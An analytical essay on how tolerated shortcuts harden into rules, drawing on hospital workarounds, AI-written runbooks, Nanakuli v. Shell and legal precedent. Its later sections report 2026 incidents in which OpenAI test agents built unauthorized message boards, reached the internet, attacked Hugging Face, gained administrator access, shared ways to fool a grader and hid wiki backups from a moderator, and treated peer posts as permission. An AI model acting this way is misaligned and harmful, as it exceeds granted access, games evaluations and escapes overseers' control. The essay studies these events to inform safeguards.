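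Finally, people may change what they do because somebody is recording it. The copied barcodes are an example, since they met the computer's requirement without the check it was meant to enforce. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, cites a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. Researchers who study workarounds worry about this too, so in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a study of four Dutch hospitals, the observers disguised what they were looking for.

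If developers reward an agent for having a scan in its log, it might scan an empty folder and then release the real code, which would be its version of the copied barcode. A search for releases without a scan would miss this, so the check would also have to compare the files scanned with the files released. Elkoussy and Perez found a milder case of a score improving for the wrong reason. They checked whether every name and number in an agent's answer had appeared in the output of its tools. A stricter prompt raised the pass rate, but for the larger models this was mostly because they refused to answer, and a refusal contains nothing to check.

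### Runbooks written from the log

Several recent systems use records of practice to write the procedure. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a test of one with a team of eight engineers at Amazon Web Services. When the team closed an incident, an agent compared the engineers' actions with the runbook. It treated any difference as a gap in the runbook and proposed an edit, which an engineer could accept or reject.

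The agent's instructions included an example of a good proposal. In the example, an engineer had changed a data-processing job to skip an unexpected field "for now" and had requested a proper fix. The proposal was to add a runbook section on how to "implement temporary workarounds while waiting for parser updates". This wording at least labels the workaround as temporary, but the system had no way to remove outdated advice, so the section could remain after the fault was fixed unless somebody gave it an expiry date or deleted it.

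D'Antonio and Xie measured how quickly the team resolved incidents, how often it updated the runbook, and how long and specific the text was. Over 17 weeks and 232 incident tickets, the runbook grew by a third, to about 82,000 words. The engineers liked the system, but the figures give little evidence that its proposals helped. The team made 28 updates for 77 tickets in the first eight weeks, before the agent began proposing edits, and 21 updates for 155 tickets in the next nine weeks. Automated alarms took an average of about 4.2 days to resolve in the first period and 4.7 in the second.

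In *FixItFlow*, Microsoft researchers Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system they built, which generates troubleshooting guides from the comments that engineers write during incidents. To prevent a language model from inventing instructions, the system requires every command in a guide to match, character for character, something an engineer wrote. This is a good defence against invented commands, but a skip flag that an engineer had used would pass. The system looks for 13 kinds of content, including "Workarounds and Fixes", both temporary and permanent.

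Of 26 engineers who rated the guides, 61.5% were positive about their clarity, 42.3% about their accuracy and 23.1% about their completeness. Only 13 answered a question about adopting a guide with minor edits, and apparently three of them said yes. The paper also reports that engineers resolved incidents 2.3 times faster when there was an associated guide. The guides may not have caused the difference, because familiar faults are probably easier to fix and also more likely to have a guide.

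Other systems learn procedures from agents' own trajectories. El Yadouni and Li's system turns repeated runs of a task into a fixed workflow and removes steps that appear to contribute nothing. For one task, requesting money through a payment app, it reduced 34 tool calls over three runs to 11. Across 56 kinds of task, the median share of calls that looked removable was 51.4%. They acknowledge that this count includes cases where an agent reread something to confirm that a change had worked. Their system has a label for steps that policy requires, but the traces alone may not show that a policy exists, so a security scan that always comes back clean could look like an unnecessary call.

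*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) combines many runs into one graph in which the most common steps stand out. In the demonstration, lower-scoring runs made extra calls away from the main path, and the paper describes these calls as candidates for pruning. If most releases skipped the scan, the one agent that ran it would be making an extra call. The published evaluation is at an early stage and uses ten hand-labelled traces to test whether the system recovers how steps depend on each other.

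These evaluations measure speed, readability, accuracy, the number of calls or task success, but not whether the recorded steps were allowed. This omission matters more as agents begin to carry out the guides themselves. *StepFly* (2025), for example, describes a system that converts troubleshooting guides into graphs of steps for agents to execute.

### How the gap disappears

Suppose the official release procedure has five steps, including the security scan, which agents have been skipping. Each of their releases has a fitness of about 0.89, as in the hospital example, so an engineer who looks at the scores can see that something is wrong. An agent then rewrites the runbook from the release log. The new procedure has four steps, so a release without a scan scores a perfect 1. The score of an agent that still runs the scan falls to 0.89, because the runbook no longer contains that step.

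Nothing about the releases has changed, but the warning now flags the agent that follows the original rule. If later agents also skip the approval step, a comparison with the new runbook will show only one missing step, although two of the original five are gone. NASA's standard for O-ring damage loosened similarly. Once somebody accepts the edit, the common practice is actually approved, not just mistaken for approved because it is frequent.

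In their hospital study, Koppel and colleagues checked each hospital's policies to decide which actions counted as workarounds. They acknowledge that some workarounds may already have become "best practices", and that the study would have missed these.

Sometimes the procedure should change. If a pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets and the scanner accepts only a single 40 mg one, neither repeating the rule to nurses nor writing their workaround into the procedure will fix the mismatch. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, and they recommend making the approved way easier than the alternative. A system that copies successful steps into a runbook records how people coped with a problem and may make a fix less likely.

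Human review helps only if the reviewer can see what an edit puts at risk. At Amazon, a reviewer rejected a proposal to check a log file that did not exist. A shortcut is harder to catch because its description is true and the reviewer may be the engineer who used it. A proposed edit should therefore list the required steps it would remove, if any, separately from the advice it would add. An engineer on the team could approve a new diagnostic command, but the person responsible for security would have to approve dropping the scan.

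The team should also keep the last procedure that people approved and score releases against it, even after an agent edits the runbook. If the security lead later decides the scan is unnecessary, they can change the approved procedure and record why. Until then, every release without a scan will still count as a departure from it.

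## When tolerated exceptions become binding in law: Nanakuli v. Shell

In American contract law, a business can owe its customer something their written contract never mentions, because both sides have acted as if it were part of the deal. Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company, the second-largest asphalt paving contractor in Hawaii, won a case against the oil company Shell on this basis.

From 1963 to 1974, Nanakuli bought all its asphalt from Shell. Their 1969 contract set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974, Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton, and Nanakuli asked to pay the old price for 7,200 tons it needed for work it had already bid on. Shell refused, and Nanakuli sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii, decided the case in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company, Inc.* (Hoffman, 1981).

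### Two price increases and a missing file

On Oahu, the largest paving contracts came from government agencies, which did not let contractors pass on later increases in the cost of materials. A paver that had bid assuming asphalt would cost $44 and then paid $76 would lose a lot of money. Suppliers therefore practised "price protection". When they raised a price, they let the paver buy what it needed for existing bids at the old price. Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier in Hawaii, did this for Nanakuli's main competitor, although their written contract did not mention it either. Shell could not name any supplier that had refused price protection before 1974.

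Shell itself had raised its price only twice before under the 1969 contract. It held the old price for four months in 1970 and three months in 1971. In a memo about the 1970 increase, a Shell official who had negotiated the contract told the local representative to "bargain" with Nanakuli if he could not "convince" it to pay the new price at once. The court took this as a sign that Shell thought Nanakuli was entitled to some protection. That reading is plausible, but a supplier might also bargain simply to keep its main customer happy.

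By 1974, the officials who had negotiated the contract were gone, and Shell had reorganized its asphalt sales. The new managers had never seen the contract until a Nanakuli executive flew to California to meet them. They wanted written proof of the earlier price holds, but because of the reorganization they could find no files from before 1972. They refused the request, and one of them said granting it would set a bad precedent. They did not ask the local representative, who had handled both price holds and still worked for Shell.

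An agent that finds a note about a skipped scan may mistake an exception for the rule. Shell's managers found no note of an exception and wrongly concluded that there had never been one. An agent could do the same when a search returns nothing, even though somebody may have deleted the record or never written it.

The jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800. The trial judge set the verdict aside, largely because of a letter Shell had sent its Hawaiian customers in November 1970. In it, Shell said it would stop guaranteeing prices for particular projects and asked customers to sign a supply contract within 15 days of winning a job. The judge believed that Nanakuli should have signed one if it wanted price protection. The appeals court replied that such a contract would not have covered a price increase between the bid and the award, and it reinstated the verdict. It ruled only that a reasonable jury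 could conclude from the evidence that Shell had agreed to hold its prices.

### How conduct adds to a written term

The case depended on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that US states have enacted with some variations. Section 1-303 now contains rules similar to those the court applied. New York's version, published by the New York State Senate as *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, defines three kinds of conduct that can help show what an agreement means.

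| Evidence of the agreement | Definition | In the Nanakuli case |
|---|---|---|
| Express terms | The words of the contract | Shell's posted price at time of delivery |
| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under the same contract that the other party knows about, could object to and accepts | The price holds of 1970 and 1971 |
| Course of dealing | Conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties | Dealings under the 1963 contract, most of which the trial judge excluded |
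| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in a place or trade that people can fairly expect it | Price protection by suppliers on Oahu |

A court must first try to read all of this evidence as consistent. If it cannot reasonably do so, each kind prevails over those below it in the table, so the express terms come first.

The court ruled that a jury could reconcile price protection with the posted price, because suppliers held their prices only after an increase and only for work already bid at a fixed price. This made price protection an exception to the written term, whereas letting the buyer choose the price would have negated it. Shell would have had the stronger case if price protection had contradicted the posted price.

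Courts have a lot of discretion in drawing the line between an exception and a contradiction. In an earlier case that Hoffman discusses, a manufacturer of electronic equipment had taken back some goods that were not defective, but another appeals court held that the written limits on the warranty still applied. Hoffman suggests that evidence of a wider trade practice might have changed the result.

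That evidence was unusually strong in Nanakuli's case, and it concerned a practice that predated the contract. Nanakuli argued that price protection had been part of the deal from the start and that the two price holds confirmed it. The case is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the idea that tolerating an exception twice creates a duty to keep allowing it.

The court also accepted the argument that Shell had failed to act in good faith. Shell's letter announcing the increase was dated 31 December and arrived on 4 January, after the new price had taken effect, whereas Chevron gave at least six weeks' notice of a similar increase. Judge Kennedy agreed with the result but wanted to limit this argument. He thought juries should not use a general idea of good faith to add a specific term to a contract unless the term rests on well-established custom or another objective standard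 of which the parties had clear notice.

### Forgiving a lapse or changing the agreement

Shell argued that the two price holds were only waivers. A party that waives a term gives up its right to insist on it without changing the term itself. Under another section of the code, as published by the New York State Senate, a party can withdraw a waiver for future performance by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on the waiver so heavily that withdrawing it would be unjust. A change to the agreement is harder to undo because both parties must consent.

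*The Course of Performance Doctrine in Commercial Contracts* (Benoliel, 2019) illustrates the problem with a gardener who agreed to mow a client's lawn on Saturdays. Throughout July, the gardener comes on Sundays instead, and the client does not object. The client may have agreed to a new day or may only have excused the change for that month.

Under the official comments on the earlier version of the rule, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a single occasion does not amount to a course of performance. Where conduct is hard to classify, courts should prefer to call it a waiver if this is needed to keep contracts flexible and prevent hardship. Shell relied on both comments. The court replied that two occasions could be enough, since Shell had raised its price only twice before the dispute, and that the jury could find Shell's conduct unambiguous.

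Legal scholars disagree about whether conduct should be able to change a written contract. Supporters argue that what people repeatedly do is the best evidence of what they now want, and that the law should protect someone who has come to rely on that conduct. Critics reply that this punishes generosity. A client who might lose the right to Saturday mowing by allowing Sunday mowing has a reason to refuse the first request. Critics call this a "rigidity effect".

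Critics also argue that people may want one rule for ordinary business and another for disputes. Small feed merchants, for example, often accept each other's weight measurements even though their contracts require officially supervised ones. They may still want a court to enforce that requirement if they have a dispute.

To test what businesses prefer, Benoliel searched 1,550 commercial contracts filed by companies with the US securities regulator. Of these, 80.06% required any change to be in writing, which Benoliel takes as evidence that most sophisticated businesses do not want their conduct to change their contracts. However, a clause that bars unwritten changes does not necessarily stop a court from using conduct to interpret the original words, as in Nanakuli. US courts also disagree about whether to enforce these clauses when the parties have behaved differently.

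### Precedent, custom and due care

Judicial precedent follows different rules. A single court decision can bind later courts, and the binding part is the reasoning that was necessary to reach the result. A later court can "distinguish" the earlier case by identifying a factual difference that matters to that reasoning, and a court with sufficient authority can overrule it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that even in systems that rely heavily on precedent, other considerations play some part in judges' decisions.

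International law can also develop from the practice of states, but only if they believe that the law requires or permits what they do. The International Court of Justice applied this test in *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equally distant from the neighbouring coasts, and argued that this method had become binding custom. Other states had drawn such lines, but the court found no proof that they had done so because they felt legally obliged to. It noted that states follow many rules of ceremony out of courtesy or convenience. The difference between what states do and what they believe the law requires resembles the one between descriptive and injunctive norms.

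Common practice is not a complete defence against a claim of carelessness. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed a forecast that would probably have persuaded them to shelter. Four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast.

Most tug owners did not supply radio receivers, but Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". This went further than the case required, because one company did equip its tugs with receivers and Hand therefore found that the industry had no settled custom on the question.

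### An approval step skipped twice

Suppose a team's release procedure also requires the security lead's approval, and an agent's memory contains the entry "Released on 4 May and 11 May without approval. No complaints." A later agent finds this while preparing another release. The table applies each rule to the entry by analogy.

| Rule | What matters | What the later agent should do |
|---|---|---|
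| Course of performance | Whether the lead knew about both releases and could have objected | Ask for approval. Even if the lead knew, two silences probably excused only those releases |
| Judicial precedent | Whether someone with authority made a decision and gave reasons | Ask for approval, because the entry records neither a decision nor reasons |
| Customary international law | Whether there is a settled practice and a belief that the rules allow it | Ask for approval, because two releases are too few and the entry does not mention any such belief |
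| *The T.J. Hooper* | Whether approval is a reasonable precaution | Ask for approval, even if every earlier agent skipped it |

The rules agree here because the entry contains so little, but they would diverge if the facts were different. If the lead had knowingly let thirty releases go ahead without approval, the course of performance would be much better evidence that the requirement no longer applied. It still might not be enough, because never asking for approval contradicts the written procedure rather than making an exception to it.

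One written decision could give an agent more to rely on than thirty occasions when the lead said nothing. Suppose the lead had ruled that changes to documentation do not need approval because they cannot affect the running software. An agent could rely on that ruling for another change to the documentation, but should not rely on it for a change to the login system, where the lead's reason does not apply. Agents miss this distinction when they treat permission for one chore as a standing rule.

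If every team in the company released software without approval and believed that company policy allowed it, the analogy with custom would support the practice. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the company could still be found careless.

### Where the analogy fails

Contract law gives weight to past conduct partly to protect people who have relied on it. Nanakuli had bid at fixed prices and could not easily pass on Shell's price increase. An agent that has skipped two approvals loses nothing if the lead insists on the third, so there is little reason to let the lead's silence about the first two bind the team.

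The approval step also protects the software's users, who had no part in the exchange. Shell could give up money it was owed, but a security lead who overlooks a missing approval puts those users at risk as well. That risk is a reason to keep the requirement even if the lead and the agents are content to ignore it.

An agent's dealings with customers are closer to Nanakuli's situation. If an agent has held a price for a customer twice, the customer may plan on a third time. The company might then be bound to hold the price again, even if a later agent has no record of the earlier dealings. When the company clears an agent's memory, it should therefore not delete the only evidence of them.

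The legal rules also depend on safeguards that a memory store usually lacks. Conduct counts as a course of performance only if the other party knew about it and could object. Judges give reasons that others can read and challenge. Nanakuli got its verdict back on appeal, and a higher court can overrule a precedent that has turned out badly. An entry in an agent's memory may influence hundreds of later actions while nobody responsible for the procedure knows the entry exists.

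### Proposals to use precedent in AI systems

Some researchers nevertheless want AI systems to reason from past cases. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes a method for people and AI systems whose written rules are vague, incomplete or in conflict. The decision-maker finds possibly relevant past cases, selects the ones that should serve as precedents, and judges the new case by them. In most of the communities studied, judgments made this way matched the community's own decisions better than judgments based on general rules did.

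*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes a broader research programme that uses legal rules, principles and methods to guide AI systems, alongside existing approaches to safety. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares judges' use of precedent with the way models learn from examples. It raises the problem that a new case may have several plausible answers, and the best one may not be the one that most closely fits past decisions.

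A recent experiment suggests that some models follow the outcome of a past case too readily. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties and similar claims. They chose 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not decide consistently. They gave the model each request with its policy and three similar past cases, which included the facts and decision but no reasons. When the researchers changed all three decisions from "deny" to "approve" without changing the facts, DeepSeek's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points.

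In one request, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after about ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. The researchers then added three weak past claims, including one from guests who had used up the hot water by leaving a tap running for an hour. DeepSeek approved the new request every time if the weak claims were recorded as successful, and never if they were recorded as failed. A judge could have treated the running-tap claim as different from the new request, whatever its outcome.

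Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also moved towards the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the larger Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. However, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and leave an average near zero. In one set of tests, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

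The cases still influenced the models after the recorded decisions were removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved requests 13 to 41 points less often after seeing strong claims than after seeing weak ones. The reason is probably contrast, since having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor compared with an apartment that has no water at all. Similarly, an agent whose memory is full of worse lapses could judge a skipped approval too leniently.

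The requests were close calls, so these results do not show how often a past decision would override a clear rule. But when a keyword search chose the past cases from a store, reversing the stored decisions moved DeepSeek's own decisions 24.9 points towards the false ones. If the system saved those decisions, the errors could spread, because later agents would have more false precedents to follow.

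Models may also need fewer precedents than a court would. Under the commercial code, a single occasion would not count as a course of performance, but in the small models that Tian and colleagues tested, one exception had almost as much effect as four.

### Notice, overruling and a no-waiver clause

Developers could build some of the missing legal safeguards into a memory system. Whenever an agent skipped a required step, the system could notify the person responsible for the procedure and record whether they had seen the message. Later agents should give no weight to that person's silence unless the record shows they saw it. Even then, silence should at most excuse that past omission, as a waiver would.

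A label that marks an action as approved could also state the facts the decision depended on, so that an agent could compare them with the new task. To overrule a decision, the responsible person would link the new ruling to the old one, and the system would always retrieve the two together. Otherwise a similarity search might return only the old decision, because its wording was closer to the new task.

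A written policy could include a no-waiver clause, which companies use so that tolerating one breach doesn't weaken their right to object to the next. Of Benoliel's 1,550 contracts, 692 had a clause requiring waivers to be in writing. For the release procedure, the clause might read: "Releases made without approval do not change this requirement, even if nobody objected. Only the security lead can change it, by editing this file." The clause would also reduce the rigidity effect, because the lead could forgive an urgent unapproved release without worrying that later agents would treat it as a new rule.

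The wording should be specific. A clause in Shell's printed contract limited the use of past dealings and waivers as evidence, but the appeals court held that it did not exclude every use. A general statement that policy takes priority could similarly let an agent argue that two skipped approvals show what the policy means.

Yao and colleagues ran the closest existing test of such a clause by telling DeepSeek that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decided the matter. The effect of the recorded decisions fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. A direct instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced it only to 29.1 points. A no-waiver clause would therefore probably help, but some agents would still follow the old entries. The release system should block each release until the lead approves it, whatever the agent finds in its memory.

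## The message boards OpenAI's agents kept in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated the attack through a message board that agents had built without permission. Other agents had kept a similar board from May until early July, when OpenAI's staff erased it while repairing a server. The new board appeared two days after the repair. Agents used both boards to leave records for later agents, although nobody had designed either one as a memory store.

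OpenAI reconstructed this history in a technical report in August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a separate study of the July board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

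### From one note to a second board

The agents worked in isolated virtual computers and got software packages from Artifactory, a shared store that OpenAI hosted. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its reasoning shows it thought a reply was unlikely. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for downloading packages.

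| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes in Artifactory and found each other's | No reported response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission, partly with information from the board | An internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and shared techniques on the board | On-call staff traced an alert to agents using the board and advised that the run need not stop |
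| 4–7 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | Staff rebuilt it, which cleared the board, and resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Built a new board | No reported response |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face credentials, shared them and attacked | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff responded to an alert, stopped the tests and disabled the board |

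The agents that built the July board were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular security flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had already found that it could create folders in Artifactory, so it wrote a request for ideas as the name of a new folder. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

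By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so most never used the board.

### How posts shaped what agents did

The agents soon developed customs for using the board. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder as an inbox and asked others to reply there, but nobody used it. On 10 July, another agent found the main list of messages too crowded and also created an inbox. Some hours later, another agent examined an inbox, decided to follow the "new convention" and made its own. Wijk and colleagues identify this as the earliest clear case of copying, since earlier agents may each have had the idea independently. Agents also posted HOLD to make others wait and VETO to object, and they named an "owner" for shared files and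 tasks.

One agent explicitly relied on precedent when a shared file disappeared and its owner was not responding. The agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It recalled how a third agent had handled a similar problem, called this "precedent" in its reasoning, and announced a countdown as that agent had done. Nobody objected, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. The agents followed a careful procedure, but the file was part of an attempt to cheat on the test.

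Other agents applied the customs carelessly. One proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and treated their silence as consent.

Agents also mistook a message from a peer for permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that its instructions did not cover them. A peer then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The peer had no more authority over Hugging Face than the first agent did. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the task but took its peers' actions as a reason to join in: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

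Agents also used the board to spread a false belief about how OpenAI would grade the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and submitting those flags would have earned full marks. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this. An agent could not easily correct the mistake, because submitting an answer ended its run before it could tell the others the result.

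PHASEONE10841 passed this belief to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. It sent the newcomer a file of findings and wrote that the grader was strict about how agents got the flag. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of agents in attempts to fool the imagined check. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, since most of the agents that joined hoped to find out how the grader worked. According to OpenAI, none of this work improved the agents' scores.

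### Why so many joined

Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. One agent then showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and soon more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period had joined.

The agents on the board had usually gone looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, so this figure does not mean that 90% of OpenAI's agents would have attacked Hugging Face. No one ran a matched group with the same tasks and no board, so the figure also cannot show how many joined because of what they read.

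Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several for each agent. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' runs from private datasets. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, the posts mattered mainly because they offered agents a way to get something they already wanted.

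To help the group, some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs. These agents had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One planned to put off such an experiment, but another agent pressed it to "honor commit", and it apparently went ahead. Unlike an ordinary memory note, the board let other agents respond when one hesitated.

One agent read about the attack, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another recognized malicious activity and decided to avoid it. In a third case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Agent 38148C vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to gain access, and the email was not sent. 38148C had also found the Hugging Face credentials, so it rejected one tactic while supporting the wider attack.

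These refusals changed little, partly because none reached a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought it was not their task or saw no way to do it. Others reported problems to the board, as if it had the authority to deal with them.

### What training may have reinforced

The agents wrote some of their early notes during reinforcement learning, so later agents could have picked up a practice on the board through changes to the model's weights as well as through the text they read.

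OpenAI used a language model to search the agents' reasoning in a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also increased.

Some of this cheating earned a reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time. The interface had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI acknowledges that rewarding such runs can reinforce the behaviour. The score determined which behaviour could be reinforced, but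 it measured only the result and not how the agent had achieved it.

OpenAI attributes the unauthorized communication to generalization from multi-agent training. It trains some models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool, and agents appear to have tried to collaborate even where they had no such tool. OpenAI found that this often began when one agent left a note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and start using the same place to collaborate.

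According to OpenAI, training then reinforced these improvised channels, which probably made agents in the July tests think of a message board more readily. This account is plausible, but OpenAI has not published how many training runs used the May board, whether they scored higher than similar runs that did not, or whether using the board contributed to their rewards. If an agent read the board and then failed its task, training might have discouraged the practice. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this because their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

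### Why the board came back

When a memory system recreates a deleted rule, it usually draws on runs it still stores. The July board is harder to explain because OpenAI states that the rebuild erased all earlier messages. If the agents inherited anything from the May board, it probably came through training.

**A learned habit.** While the May board existed, OpenAI trained the research model whose agents later built the July board. About 95% of the agents in the attack used this model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish how many agents of each kind it launched, which makes that share weaker evidence that the habit was particular to the research model. The July agents changed the old method by writing messages in folder names instead of files. But OpenAI had restricted what agents could do in Artifactory, so even agents with a strong habit might have had to change their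 method.

The agent that left the first note in May had no board to copy, so an agent could clearly come up with the idea on its own. PHASEONE10841's reasoning in July also reads as if it discovered the idea independently. It created test folders while looking for a way to cheat, noticed that other agents were using Artifactory, and only after about seven hours realized that folder names could carry messages. Other agents had started a smaller board by a different method earlier that day, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it.

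However, two agents that run on the same model do not invent things independently. If training had made the model quick to think of contacting its peers, each copy could rediscover the board without its reasoning showing that it had learned to do so.

**Impossible tasks.** ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the July board. Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to find the board and use it. The agent that wrote the first note in May also could not complete its task, because of the missing file.

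This is the best-supported explanation of why agents looked for help, but it does not explain why they asked each other instead of giving up or reporting that the task was impossible. The three explanations are compatible. Most likely, the agents started searching because their tasks had no honest solution, wrote on Artifactory because it gave them a place to do so, and contacted each other because multi-agent training had inclined them to. The evidence that the July board depended on the May one is much weaker.

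Researchers could separate these causes by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's training would leave out every run that had used a board. They would then give both copies the same unsolvable tasks and an empty shared store, and count how often each started a board. Repeating this with solvable tasks would show how much the impossibility of the tasks affected that count. Other experiments have shown that models can pick up traits from training data, but nobody has published such a test for the boards.

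Later agents built on earlier agents' work when the text survived, and they needed only access to it, with no special training. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the second board and adopted its method of signing messages to prove who had written them. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

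### Messages on public wikis

In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a public website as a message board. The researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The agents shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI said this activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

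The group's published data contain 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names, according to TechSpot. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives higher figures of 18,000 messages and 3,700 names. The agents chose their own names, so a name does not necessarily represent a separate agent.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the timeline. Agents made test edits on a wiki on 11 May, the day before the first note in Artifactory, and began posting lists of links to DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator removed the clutter on 2 June. Two weeks later, agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart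 from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

Here the record survived deletion because agents deliberately made copies and told later readers where to find them. Anyone cleaning up such a site therefore has to look for copies as well as the original pages, possibly while agents are still making more.

Nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that reinforcement learning may have built knowledge of the site into the model, so that new agents already knew where to look. The practice would then have passed to them through the model's weights, but Willison presents this only as a possibility and asks OpenAI to confirm or deny it.

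noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a company blog post, proposes that the wiki was a focal point. This is the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to find it obvious. Copies of one model would be especially likely to converge, since they have learned the same associations. The way the researchers found the wiki gives this idea some support. They asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included the type of wiki software that DseWiki appears to use. But many sites use similar software, so this explains the choice of software better than the choice of site.

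Agents might also have found the messages through ordinary web searches. If one agent posted an answer on a public page, another with the same question could have found it and replied there. This would not require special training, or a focal point after the first post. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how the first agents reached DseWiki and whether later ones went there directly or followed a search result.

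Volunteers soon found more sites. Fortune (2026) reported roughly 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Researchers were still finding new places where agents had gathered as of 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), so the published counts are minimums.

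### What staff let pass

OpenAI's staff also failed to act on the boards, which was a separate problem from agents following their peers' posts. There is no evidence that the agents knew staff had seen the May board, so there is no reason to think they took staff's inaction as approval. But by leaving the board in place, staff gave agents more time to use it and let training continue while they did.

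The decision on 27 June is the clearest example of tolerance. Responders had linked an alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. The staff may have regarded strange behaviour as normal in a test of hacking ability, which would resemble the shifting standard Vaughan described at NASA. One decision is too little evidence to establish such a pattern.

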